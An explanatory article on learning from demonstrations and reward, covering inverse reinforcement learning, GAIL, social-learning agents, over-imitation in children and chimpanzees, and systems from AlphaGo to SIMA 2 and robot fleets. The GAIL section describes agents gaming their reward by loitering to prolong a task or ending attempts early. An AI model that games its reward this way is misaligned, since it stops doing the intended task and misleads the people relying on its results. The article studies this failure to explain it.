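In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then maximises it. Suppose a person carrying dishes to the sink always takes seven steps round a rug instead of four across it. If each step carries a penalty of 1, crossing the rug must add a penalty of at least 3 to explain the detour. A robot that has inferred this penalty can avoid rugs in a kitchen with a different layout, whereas a robot trained by behavioural cloning may have learned only when to turn.

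Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Brian Ziebart and colleagues reduced the ambiguity in 2008 by assuming that demonstrators choose better routes more often but not always. In the simplest case, the probability of a route τ is

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′))

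where r(τ) is the total reward along the route and the sum covers all possible routes. If the person goes round the rug nine times out of ten, the total for going round must be log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the total for crossing. Going round takes three extra steps, so the cost of crossing is about 5.2.

More recordings make this estimate more precise but cannot remove all of the ambiguity. By the shaping theorem, adding differences of potential to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so nobody can use demonstrations of that behaviour to distinguish the original reward from the modified one. The recordings also don't show whether the person was protecting the rug or avoiding a cat asleep on it. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) add in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* that these methods usually need demonstrations in the learner's own states and actions. The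 methods also need assumptions about the form of the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of known features, and planning can amplify small errors in the estimated reward.

### Reward for resemblance

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, skips the separate search for the demonstrator's reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for being hard to distinguish. If D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that action a in situation s came from the demonstrator, the objective is

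min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over the agent's behaviour under its policy π. Training adjusts the classifier to increase the expression's value and the policy to reduce it. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness.

In a common version, the agent receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at each step, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the step came from the demonstrator. The reward rises from about 0.1 when D is 0.1 to 2.3 when D is 0.9. Suppose the demonstrator sets plates down gently three times as often as a robot does. The best possible classifier then gives this action a D of 0.75, and the robot earns about 1.4 for it. As the robot does it more often, D falls towards 0.5 and the reward falls towards 0.7.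 The robot also has a reason to recover from mistakes, which cloning does not give it, because returning to the situations in the recordings earns more reward. In Ho and Ermon's simulated control tasks, agents came close to the demonstrator's performance with few demonstrations, but they needed a great deal of practice.

Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described in 2018 how the sign of this reward can bias what an agent learns. Because −log(1 − D) is never negative, an agent may earn more by prolonging the task than by finishing it. A robot that finishes in ten steps, with D = 0.75 at each, earns about 14 in total, while one that loiters for 100 steps at D = 0.2 earns about 22, although it looks much less like the demonstrator. Some implementations use log D instead, which is never positive, so the agent may learn to end the attempt as quickly as possible.

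The classifier can also use differences unrelated to the task. If the recordings come from a sunny kitchen and the robot practises under a lamp, the light alone identifies the robot. D then stays near zero whatever the robot does, so the reward gives the robot almost nothing to learn from. Another common fault is mode collapse, in which the agent learns one of the demonstrated styles well and ignores the rest.

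Animators and roboticists have used the method to produce natural movement. In *AMP* (2021), Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained simulated figures on a weighted sum of a task reward and a style reward:

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

Here D is a score that training pushes towards 1 for human motion and −1 for the figure's motion. The style reward is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The classifier takes pairs of successive poses as input, so it can learn from recordings of human movement without information about which muscles or motors produced it. The figure could learn to walk to a target and punch it from separate clips of walking and punching, because the task reward determined when each was useful. Peng and colleagues found that their figures were prone to mode collapse with large, varied collections of clips.

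### Copying because it works

If an agent is rewarded for resembling demonstrations, someone still has to choose them. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent maximising an ordinary reward would learn from others without chosen demonstrations, because other agents are part of its environment. A baby, for example, sees some of what its mother does, from its own position, but has no dataset of her muscle movements. It may benefit from choosing the same food as she does, even if it picks the food up differently. It also has to work out which behaviour to avoid.

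*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) includes a short proof that reward alone cannot teach an agent to copy another under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, keeps a separate value for every state, and receives a reward that the other agent's behaviour does not affect. The state then already contains everything that determines the reward, so watching the other agent provides no further useful information. Copying becomes worth learning when other agents reveal something the agent cannot see, or something it could see but has not learned to use.

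Borsa and colleagues placed a learner and a scripted teacher in two simulated rooms with a goal in one of the eight corners. The teacher always knew which corner held the goal. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher. When the learner could see the goal, the teacher's presence did not affect how well the learner eventually did. When the goal was hidden, a learner on its own would have to check 4.5 corners on average, but one paired with the teacher learned to follow it. This skill transferred almost immediately to a layout with more rooms.

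When Borsa and colleagues then removed the teacher, the learner waited for it to appear and did not try to leave the first room. It had never needed to remember the rooms, because the teacher always led the way. They fixed this by hiding the teacher for a growing share of the training, from a quarter of the time up to all of it, until the learner could find goals alone.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts that had greater skill but no hidden information. Agents moved around a 13-by-13 grid and had to visit three identical-looking goal tiles in an order that changed between episodes. The first tile always gave a reward of 1, each later tile gave 1 if it was next in the order, and a wrong tile gave −1.5. After the first tile, a random choice between the other two averages −0.25, so an agent that cannot use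 what it finds out does best to stop there. All the agents trained alone stopped after the first tile, as did all the ordinary reinforcement learning agents trained alongside experts.

The learning rule explains why watching the experts did not help. In the policy-gradient method that these agents used, the change to the policy is proportional to

Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

where Rₜ is the agent's own return after step t, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make the chosen action more likely. If an agent watches an expert fetch a key and open a door but earns nothing itself in that episode, every Rₜ is zero and the observation changes nothing. The reward is sparse for the observer even when the expert succeeds.

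Ndousse and colleagues added a second training task, predicting the next image from the current one and the agent's own action. The network can then learn from a door opening whether or not a reward follows, and to predict the next image well, the agent has to predict what the expert will do. In most training runs with this task, the agents ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed it once the order was clear. When the experts were less skilled, only one run in five produced an agent better than them.

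The agents could also use new experts in new environments. Ndousse and colleagues moved them, without further training, to three environments: a four-goal version of the task, a set of four rooms, and a maze. Each had an expert that knew how to behave there. In all three, agents trained by imitation learning did worse than the three-goal experts they had copied. The social learners beat those original experts in the four-goal version and the maze. As in the earlier experiment, the social learners lost much of their ability to act alone if they always trained with experts. Switching to a mixture of 75% solo and 25% social episodes prevented this, and the resulting agent did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

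### Remembering a demonstration

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) extended the same game to a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. The agent had to visit four or more coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward of 1 for a correct sphere and −1 for a wrong one. Every order also worked in reverse. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in 12 for five. A scripted expert that knew the order came and went during training. The aim was to train an agent that could watch a demonstration once, remember it, and repeat it after the expert had left.

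They measured success with the formula

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

where CT stands for cultural transmission and E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 20, 10 and 0, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that scores 18, 16 and 2 also has a CT of 0.75, though it remembers far more. Perfect following and perfect memory bring CT close to 1.

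In the 2022 version of the study, the trained agent scored 0.85 on four-sphere tasks in an obstacle-free world larger than any it had trained in. The demonstrator was a recording of a person, although the agent had trained only with scripted experts. Following alone cannot produce a score that high, and in separate tests the agent kept collecting reward for several periods of 900 steps after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues also checked that the agent was using the demonstration rather than working out the order by itself. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

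The agent's score fell to zero when the researchers removed its memory, the expert, or an extra training task of predicting the expert's position. An agent whose expert never left during training learned to follow but not to remember. In complicated worlds, the researchers also needed a curriculum that made the tasks harder as the agent improved. If the tasks stayed small and simple, the agent eventually stopped depending on the expert, tested the spheres for itself, and scored slightly higher than the expert. Agents trained without an expert did not learn to experiment.

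Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this as a skill that an agent can learn purely from individual reward. That is true in the sense that the agent was not rewarded for resembling an expert, but the designers also supplied competent experts, arranged for them to leave, and used a prediction task to train the network to track their positions. Borsa and colleagues did not need such a task, perhaps because following was enough to solve their task and, in the simplest version, the teacher's position had its own channel in the learner's input. The three experiments show that an ordinary reward can make copying worthwhile, but an agent may never discover this if it does not attend to others.

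The agent was poor at choosing whom to copy. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left, losing reward each time. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this misgeneralisation, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts and had learned to follow whoever was there. They suggest training with unreliable experts and with experts that have other goals. They also acknowledge that all the human demonstrations came from one member of their team, and that the method assumes short tasks, visible goals and no irreversible mistakes.

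All these agents depended on preprogrammed or pretrained experts. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues let successive generations of agents learn partly from their predecessors and partly on their own. In their simulated tasks, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This process is closer to how human knowledge accumulates, though the tasks were far simpler than what people pass on.

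### A proposal to reward mutual imitation

A short online post, *Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach*, proposes that reward-driven imitation explains human intelligence and could produce general intelligence in machines. Agents would be rewarded for satisfying basic needs and for imitating each other. The post gives the example of babies, who cannot know how useful speech will be years later. They see adults talking, talk in response, and find it rewarding straight away. A reward for imitation would therefore solve the problem of delayed reward, because the agent would learn skills long before they became useful.

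The post then uses this idea to explain the gap between people and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated recently in evolutionary terms, and their common ancestor already had a highly evolved brain. The post argues that it would be strange if a little more optimisation had made humans so much better at discovering things. A stronger link between two existing systems, social behaviour and the dopamine system (which the post treats as the brain's reward signal), would be a smaller change with a larger effect. For machines, the post argues on practical grounds that future hardware will run many processes in parallel, which suits large groups of agents that learn from each other.

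A group of agents rewarded for imitating each other could easily settle on useless behaviour. Suppose each agent receives 1 per step for acting like the others and 5 for finding food, which takes about 100 steps of searching alone. Standing still together earns 1 per step, while leaving to search earns an average of 0.05 per step. GAIL avoids this because the demonstrations are fixed and come from someone competent. A group starting from scratch would need a carefully weighted reward, or some way to recognise successful agents and copy only them. The grid world of Ndousse and colleagues made this possible by changing an agent's colour as it earned reward.

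The post also describes machine learning as lagging severely in natural language because people learn it by imitation. Language models have since overcome this problem by predicting text, with no reward for imitation during pretraining. Machines therefore don't need such a reward to learn language, whatever its role in children.

One commenter asked why AI systems would need to imitate each other when they could copy software directly. The objection is good when one agent has a skill and another can run the same program. It is weaker when two agents have each learned something different, since copying one over the other would erase what the second had learned. It does not apply to learning from people, because nobody can copy their brains. Bhoopchand and colleagues mention a kitchen robot that has to adapt when a new chef arrives, and watching the chef would be useful even if robots could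 easily exchange software.

Another commenter asked for a citation for the claim that human brains reward imitation more strongly than chimpanzee brains do. The post cites no source for this claim, though its explanation of the human advantage depends on it.

### What children and apes copy

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a large set of tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that the three species did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and causality. The children were much better at social problems, such as learning by imitation, communicating by gesture and reading intentions. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The comparison therefore does not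 show how the adults of each species differ.

The result supports part of the proposal, because if people were simply better at discovering things, children should also have done better on the physical problems. But children might copy well because they find imitation more rewarding or because they better understand what a demonstrator is trying to do, and a test score cannot distinguish between these explanations. The children also did better at reading intentions, which a stronger reward for imitation would not directly explain.

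*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes a puzzle box designed to distinguish copying an action from using it to get a result. A person pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front to retrieve food. An observer could see the stick hit a barrier in the first step if the box was clear, but could not tell that the step was useless if the box was opaque.

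Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six took part. Among those that started with the opaque box, the median chimpanzee made 59% of its stick insertions into the useless top hole, and the median fell to 6% with the clear box. Among those that started with the clear box, the median was zero and rose only to about 8% with the opaque box. Separate tests confirmed that the chimpanzees generally understood that a tool must touch the food and that a barrier would block the tool.

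Sixteen children, aged three and four, saw the same demonstration with a sticker as the prize, and they copied the useless step with both boxes. Horner and Whiten had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room while they tried, to reduce pressure to conform. Researchers now call this over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies found it in adults and across cultures but not in apes. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a similar box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. Most of the children and adults who watched an apparent visitor open it copied every useless action.

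In this test, the chimpanzees behaved as if they copied to get results, while the children behaved as if copying were valuable in itself. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* discusses the interpretation that apes copy an action only when they need it to get food. On that view, apes can imitate but lack the motive, which is close to what the post claims. But the contrast between the species is not absolute. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* describes experiments in which chimpanzees copied local traditions, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* notes that young children are selective about whom they copy and when.

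A special reward for imitation is only one possible explanation of over-imitation. Children may believe that the useless step is necessary and copy it simply because they want the sticker. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more sensitive to cultural conventions or may focus more on the demonstrator's actions than on the result. Attention could also explain some of the difference between children and chimpanzees. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that human infants learn to watch their caregivers because they cannot yet move around and explore, as young chimpanzees can. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents likewise began to learn from experts only when an extra training task made them track where the experts were, with no change to the reward.

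Those agents also copied a demonstration that was losing them reward, although they had never been rewarded for imitation itself. Copying had earned them reward so consistently during training that they continued even when it did not. A child who has learned that adults usually have good reasons for what they do might copy a useless step in the same way. Over-imitation is therefore compatible with the post's claim about the brain but is not evidence for it.

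A better test would measure how much children and young chimpanzees will give up to copy. Experimenters could use a clear box, check that each participant understands which step is useless, and then take away part of the prize whenever a participant performs that step. If children kept performing it and chimpanzees did not, the children's copying would be unlikely to come from a mistake about causes. It could still come from a learned habit, so testing the claim about dopamine would also require measuring the brain's response to imitation in both species.

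## Agents trained first on demonstrations and then on reward

An agent that imitates a person soon does something useful, but it does not learn which of its mistakes matter. It can learn this from reward, provided that it earns some. Engineers therefore often train an agent in two stages, first on demonstrations and then on reward.

### A lock with 20 choices

A hypothetical lock has 20 positions. At each position, an agent picks one of four symbols, only one of which is right. It gets no feedback until it has made all 20 choices. If every choice is right, the lock opens and the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0 and starts again.

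An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion tries. At a thousand tries a second, it would take about 35 years on average to get its first reward.

Now suppose the agent first learns to imitate a person who knows how to open the lock, and makes the right choice 80% of the time at each position. It gets all 20 positions right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 tries. This is too unreliable to be useful, but the agent now earns rewards often enough to learn from them. Each success makes the right choices more likely. At 90% per position the agent opens the lock 12% of the time, and at 99% it opens it 82% of the time. Training on reward can therefore make the agent reliable without further demonstrations.

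A demonstration can also help an agent that does not copy it. If the first 19 of the 20 positions are already set as the demonstrator set them, the agent has only the last choice to make, and guessing at random takes four tries on average. The agent then starts one position earlier, needs about four more tries to find that choice, and finishes with the choice it has already learned. Working back through all 20 positions this way takes about 20 × 4 = 80 tries.

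The figure of 87 assumes that the clone's errors are independent and equally likely at every position. A clone that was always right at 19 positions and always wrong at the other would be right 95% of the time but would never open the lock. The clone also has to be fairly accurate, because at 60% per position it would open the lock only once in about 27,000 tries. The figure of 80 assumes that the agent remembers a right choice perfectly after one success, and that someone can put the lock into any state from the recording.

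If the combination never changed, the agent could open the lock by replaying the person's 20 choices. Learning is useful when the right choices depend on something that varies, such as a picture on the lock. The clone's 80% then measures how well it handles pictures that weren't in the demonstrations.

### Four ways to combine copying and reward

The simplest method uses the cloned policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning. It requires recordings of actions that the agent can take, and a clone that still sometimes tries other actions. The main danger is that the agent loses the behaviour it copied. A clone has no value function, so an actor-critic agent starts with largely arbitrary predictions of reward, and the first policy updates based on them can damage a good policy. The agent can also forget skills that it needs late in a task while it is still practising the early part.

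*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DQfD, a method that keeps using demonstrations throughout training. A deep Q-learning agent normally stores its recent steps in a replay memory, learns from samples of them and discards the oldest. According to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), a DQfD agent never discards the demonstrator's steps and samples them disproportionately often. It first trains on the demonstrations alone, then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience.

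A recording contains the result of the demonstrator's action but not the results of the alternatives. The network's values for those alternatives are guesses, and because Q-learning uses the highest value in each state, one guess that is far too high can spread to earlier states. DQfD adds a term to its training objective to prevent this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies the method to a team of five drones, gives it as

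J = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and the maximum is over all actions a. The margin l is zero for the demonstrator's action and positive for the others. Suppose the margin is 0.8, the person's action has a value of 4 and another action has a value of 3.9. The penalty is then (3.9 + 0.8) − 4 = 0.7, and training reduces it until the person's action is ahead by at least 0.8.

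In tests on 42 Atari games, DQfD outperformed a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games over the first million steps. The agent without demonstrations took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation in 39 games, but it beat the best demonstration in only 14. This may be partly because the margin keeps favouring the demonstrator's action even when that action was a mistake. The method needs a set of actions small enough to compare one by one.

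A third method penalises the agent for drifting away from the human policy. The agent maximises

E[total reward] − β KL(π ‖ π_human)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the clone. It is zero if they are the same. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the policy that best balances the two terms:

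π(a) ∝ π_human(a) exp(A(a)/β)

A(a) is the advantage of action a, which is how much more reward it brings than the human policy's average. Suppose people wipe a table in circles 90% of the time and in straight strokes 10% of the time, and the advantage of straight strokes is higher by 1. With β = 1, the agent uses straight strokes 23% of the time. With β = 0.3, it uses them 76% of the time. But if people used straight strokes only once in 10,000 wipes, the agent with β = 0.3 would still use them only about 0.3% of the time, and if people never used them, the agent wouldn't either. The penalty therefore preserves useful human habits but also suppresses good actions that people rarely take. β should be large enough to preserve those habits and small enough to avoid suppressing the rare actions too much.

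The fourth method starts the agent at points along a demonstration. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI used it in 2018 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse. Their agent started near the end of a single recorded human game and moved its starting point back whenever it could match the recorded score from there. It eventually scored 74,500 points. The method needs only the recorded states, so it works without a record of the player's button presses. But it also requires an environment that engineers can reset to any recorded moment. This is possible in an emulator but not in a real kitchen, where a broken plate can't be restored. An agent that only ever starts on one path may also perform badly when it leaves that path.

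Before these systems existed, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) proposed similar ideas for general agents in *Raising AI*. They argued that an artificial agent would need an upbringing, because no human or animal becomes very intelligent when left to itself. They listed nine kinds of tutoring, including demonstration, extra rewards, taking over the learner's controls, and starting with easy versions of a task. They illustrated most of these with a small Q-learning agent that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid or solve a sliding puzzle. The agent needed fewer steps when its starting positions began close to the goal and moved further away, and also when it was forced to take the right actions. They stressed that the examples were illustrations and did not show that any method was better in general. A table of Q-values can also reproduce a forced action perfectly, which a robot arm cannot.

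### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes how DeepMind first trained a network to imitate expert moves, then used its weights as the starting point for a second network trained on reward. The cloned network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server, and it predicted 57% of their moves correctly. The second network played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded according to whether it won or lost. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the cloned network.

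AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. A network trained to imitate human moves worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger one trained on reward. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on reward concentrates on a single best move. Training on reward did help with judging positions, since the network that estimated the winner worked better when it had learned from the reward-trained player's games.

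AlphaGo's search could also choose moves that humans would rarely play. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that, by its network's estimate, had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a human game.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started with random play and learned from a search that looked ahead about 1,600 times before each move. Because the search usually found better moves than the network alone, DeepMind trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

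That result does not isolate the effect of human data, because DeepMind had also improved the network and the learning method. DeepMind also trained the same network on human games alone. This network played better at first and always predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The comparison did not include a network trained on human games and then on reward, so it does not show what that combination would have achieved.

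AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and received some hand-made features of the board. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The hand-made features and other differences in training may account for part of that margin. Still, starting from human games did not give AlphaGo Master a lasting advantage and may have held it back.

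AlphaZero then used the same approach for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, again without human games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In that time, DeepMind generated an enormous number of games on 5,000 specialised processors.

### StarCraft needed the human games

A year after publishing AlphaZero's full results, DeepMind described AlphaStar (2019), a system that depended heavily on human data. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. An agent has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

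DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. The agent then trained on reward in a league of opponents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Human data still guided this stage. The agent was penalized for drifting from the policy it had learned by imitation, and it often earned extra reward for following an opening from a human game. The final version reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players.

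DeepMind also trained versions with parts of the system removed, using one map, one match-up and shorter training. The version without human data ended up far weaker than those that used it. The designers attribute this to the difficulty of discovering new strategies through reward alone. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it will lose more often, so the reward pushes it back to ground units. Learning that aircraft can be better would require thousands of coordinated actions, which the agent is very unlikely to find by chance. Human games contain whole strategies of this kind, which the agent can learn by imitation.

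The training was too short to show whether an agent without human data would eventually have caught up. But AlphaStar had an exact simulator, an exact reward and opponents that improved with it, as AlphaGo Zero did, and these were not enough to make up for the lack of human data within the training it received.

### Minecraft

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and can do almost anything. There is no opponent who learns alongside the agent. To find a diamond, the player must collect wood, make a series of better tools, and dig. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that this takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

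In 2022 OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) used online Minecraft videos as demonstrations. The videos do not record which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI first paid people to play while software recorded their actions. It trained a network on those recordings to infer the action between two frames, and used that network to label the online videos. Hafner and colleagues report that this took about 2,500 hours of paid play and 270,000 hours of video. A model trained to imitate the labelled videos learned only basic skills. When Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 one-hour games, it made sticks in 53% of them and never made a pickaxe.

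OpenAI then rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it made one in about 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent that started from random weights and trained on the same reward earned almost no reward. A version that started from the clone but had no penalty for drifting from it got no further than chopping wood and making a crafting table, probably because it forgot how to make better tools while it practised the first steps. Even with cloning, the reward stage used 194,000 hours of play, or about 22 years.

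*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports a counterexample to the idea that agents need human data in an open world. An agent called Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds from reward alone, in 100 million steps. It learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practised within the model's predictions. Learning to predict gave the agent something to learn from at every step, even when it received no reward.

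Dreamer 3 also had an easier interface. VPT had to craft each tool by dragging items around a grid with the mouse, whereas Dreamer 3 could craft a tool with a single action and read its inventory directly. This removed many of the steps that the agent had to get right. Because the interfaces differed, the comparison does not settle how much human data helps, but it does show that changes to the actions, inputs and learning method can partly replace demonstrations.

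Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, returned to mouse and keyboard controls in Minecraft. It trained entirely from recordings and did not play the real game until its final test. It first learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of human play. Then it cloned the human actions and learned to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron. Finally, it practised those tasks in the world model, with a penalty for drifting from the cloned policy.

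The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test games in which different agents reached each milestone.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from a pretrained language and vision model | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, then training on reward | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

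Training on reward hardly changed how often the agent reached the early milestones, which the cloned agent usually reached anyway, and helped most with the iron tools. It also made the agent faster, reducing the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Both effects are expected, since a small improvement at each step matters more when the chain of steps is longer. But learning to predict the game made a larger difference than reward did. Cloning from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%.

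Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 games (0.7%). The agent received a fixed list of 25 subtasks to follow in order, so it did not have to plan the route to a diamond. A policy trained in a world model is also limited by the quality of that model. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of less than ten seconds and sometimes changes the items in the inventory.

### Following instructions in virtual worlds

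A program can compute the reward in all these games, but it is hard to write a reward for every request that someone might make of an agent in a house. DeepMind's interactive agents, developed between 2020 and 2022, had to follow spoken-style requests in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. Pairs of people provided the demonstrations. One person made requests or asked questions, and the other acted on them.

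The first version, in 2020, combined cloning with a reward for resembling people, of the kind GAIL uses. A 2021 version learned mainly by imitation and interacted successfully with cooperative people 75% of the time. In 2022 DeepMind asked people to watch the agents and mark the moments when they made progress or a mistake. It trained a reward model on those marks, then used the model's output as the reward for further training the cloned agent. The agent improved on every measure DeepMind used, including live sessions with people. The learned reward served the same purpose as a designed one by indicating which of the agent's copied habits worked.

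*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the current version of this line of work, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. The team started from a version of Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it on a mixture of human play and ordinary Gemini data. The agent then practised for verifiable rewards. For example, a program might check whether the text "wood collected" had appeared on the screen.

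On the games it trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human players. The more important test for general intelligence used two games it had never trained in, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was over 10% higher than SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. One success among many attempts was enough to count a category, so these counts are not success rates.

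People who did not know the games also found the tasks hard, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warn against comparing these figures directly with the agents'. People tended to run out of time, while the agents explored badly. People also learned the game's rules within two or three tasks.

Gemini's knowledge was probably essential to the improvement on new games, but it was not enough. Without training on play, the same small version of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks across ten training environments, and a larger version succeeded on 7.0%. Training on play can also damage what the language model already knows. After both stages, SIMA 2's scores were lower than the original model's by a relative 8% on a coding test, 15% on competition mathematics and about 20% on graduate-level science questions.

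SIMA 2 could also improve in ASKA without more human play. One Gemini model set it tasks, and another scored recordings of its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, it had practised these tasks, and Gemini supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores.

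In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces worlds the agent can move around in. It then did better than before on most of the tasks in generated natural scenes, where it had not practised. The tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so this shows some transfer of a fairly narrow skill.

### Robots

Robots need demonstrations most, because each attempt takes real time and can break something. But demonstrations don't show everything a robot can do. A person who steers a robot by remote control usually moves it more slowly than it could go, so a robot that copied the demonstration perfectly would be slow too.

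Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, trained a robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise particular jobs. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. As a reward, the robot received −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. If the robot succeeds, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left.

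Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 100 more steps to make a coffee. The robot takes 10 steps to pick up the cup, and the prediction falls to 80. The prediction fell by 20 in only 10 steps, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot had instead knocked the cup over in those 10 steps and the prediction had risen to 150, the advantage would have been −10 − 150 + 100 = −60.

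Amin and colleagues labelled each recorded action by whether its advantage was above a threshold. They trained the model to predict all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an input. During use, they set the label to "positive" so that the model produced the kind of action that had worked well. The second stage was therefore behavioural cloning again, but on data labelled using the reward. A person could also take over during practice to correct a mistake, as in DAgger, and those corrections were always labelled positive. Amin and colleagues note that corrections can fix large errors but do little for speed or subtle faults, so the reward was still needed.

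On the hardest jobs, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the reward stage more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The robots had practised these kinds of jobs, although the details vary each time.

Research in 2026 has moved from single tasks to groups of robots that keep learning after deployment. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes training one policy on the pooled experience of 16 two-armed robots, including corrections by people. The policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, with the largest gains on tasks lasting three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method for 96 robots to learn from the outcomes of their attempts, without further demonstrations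 or corrections.

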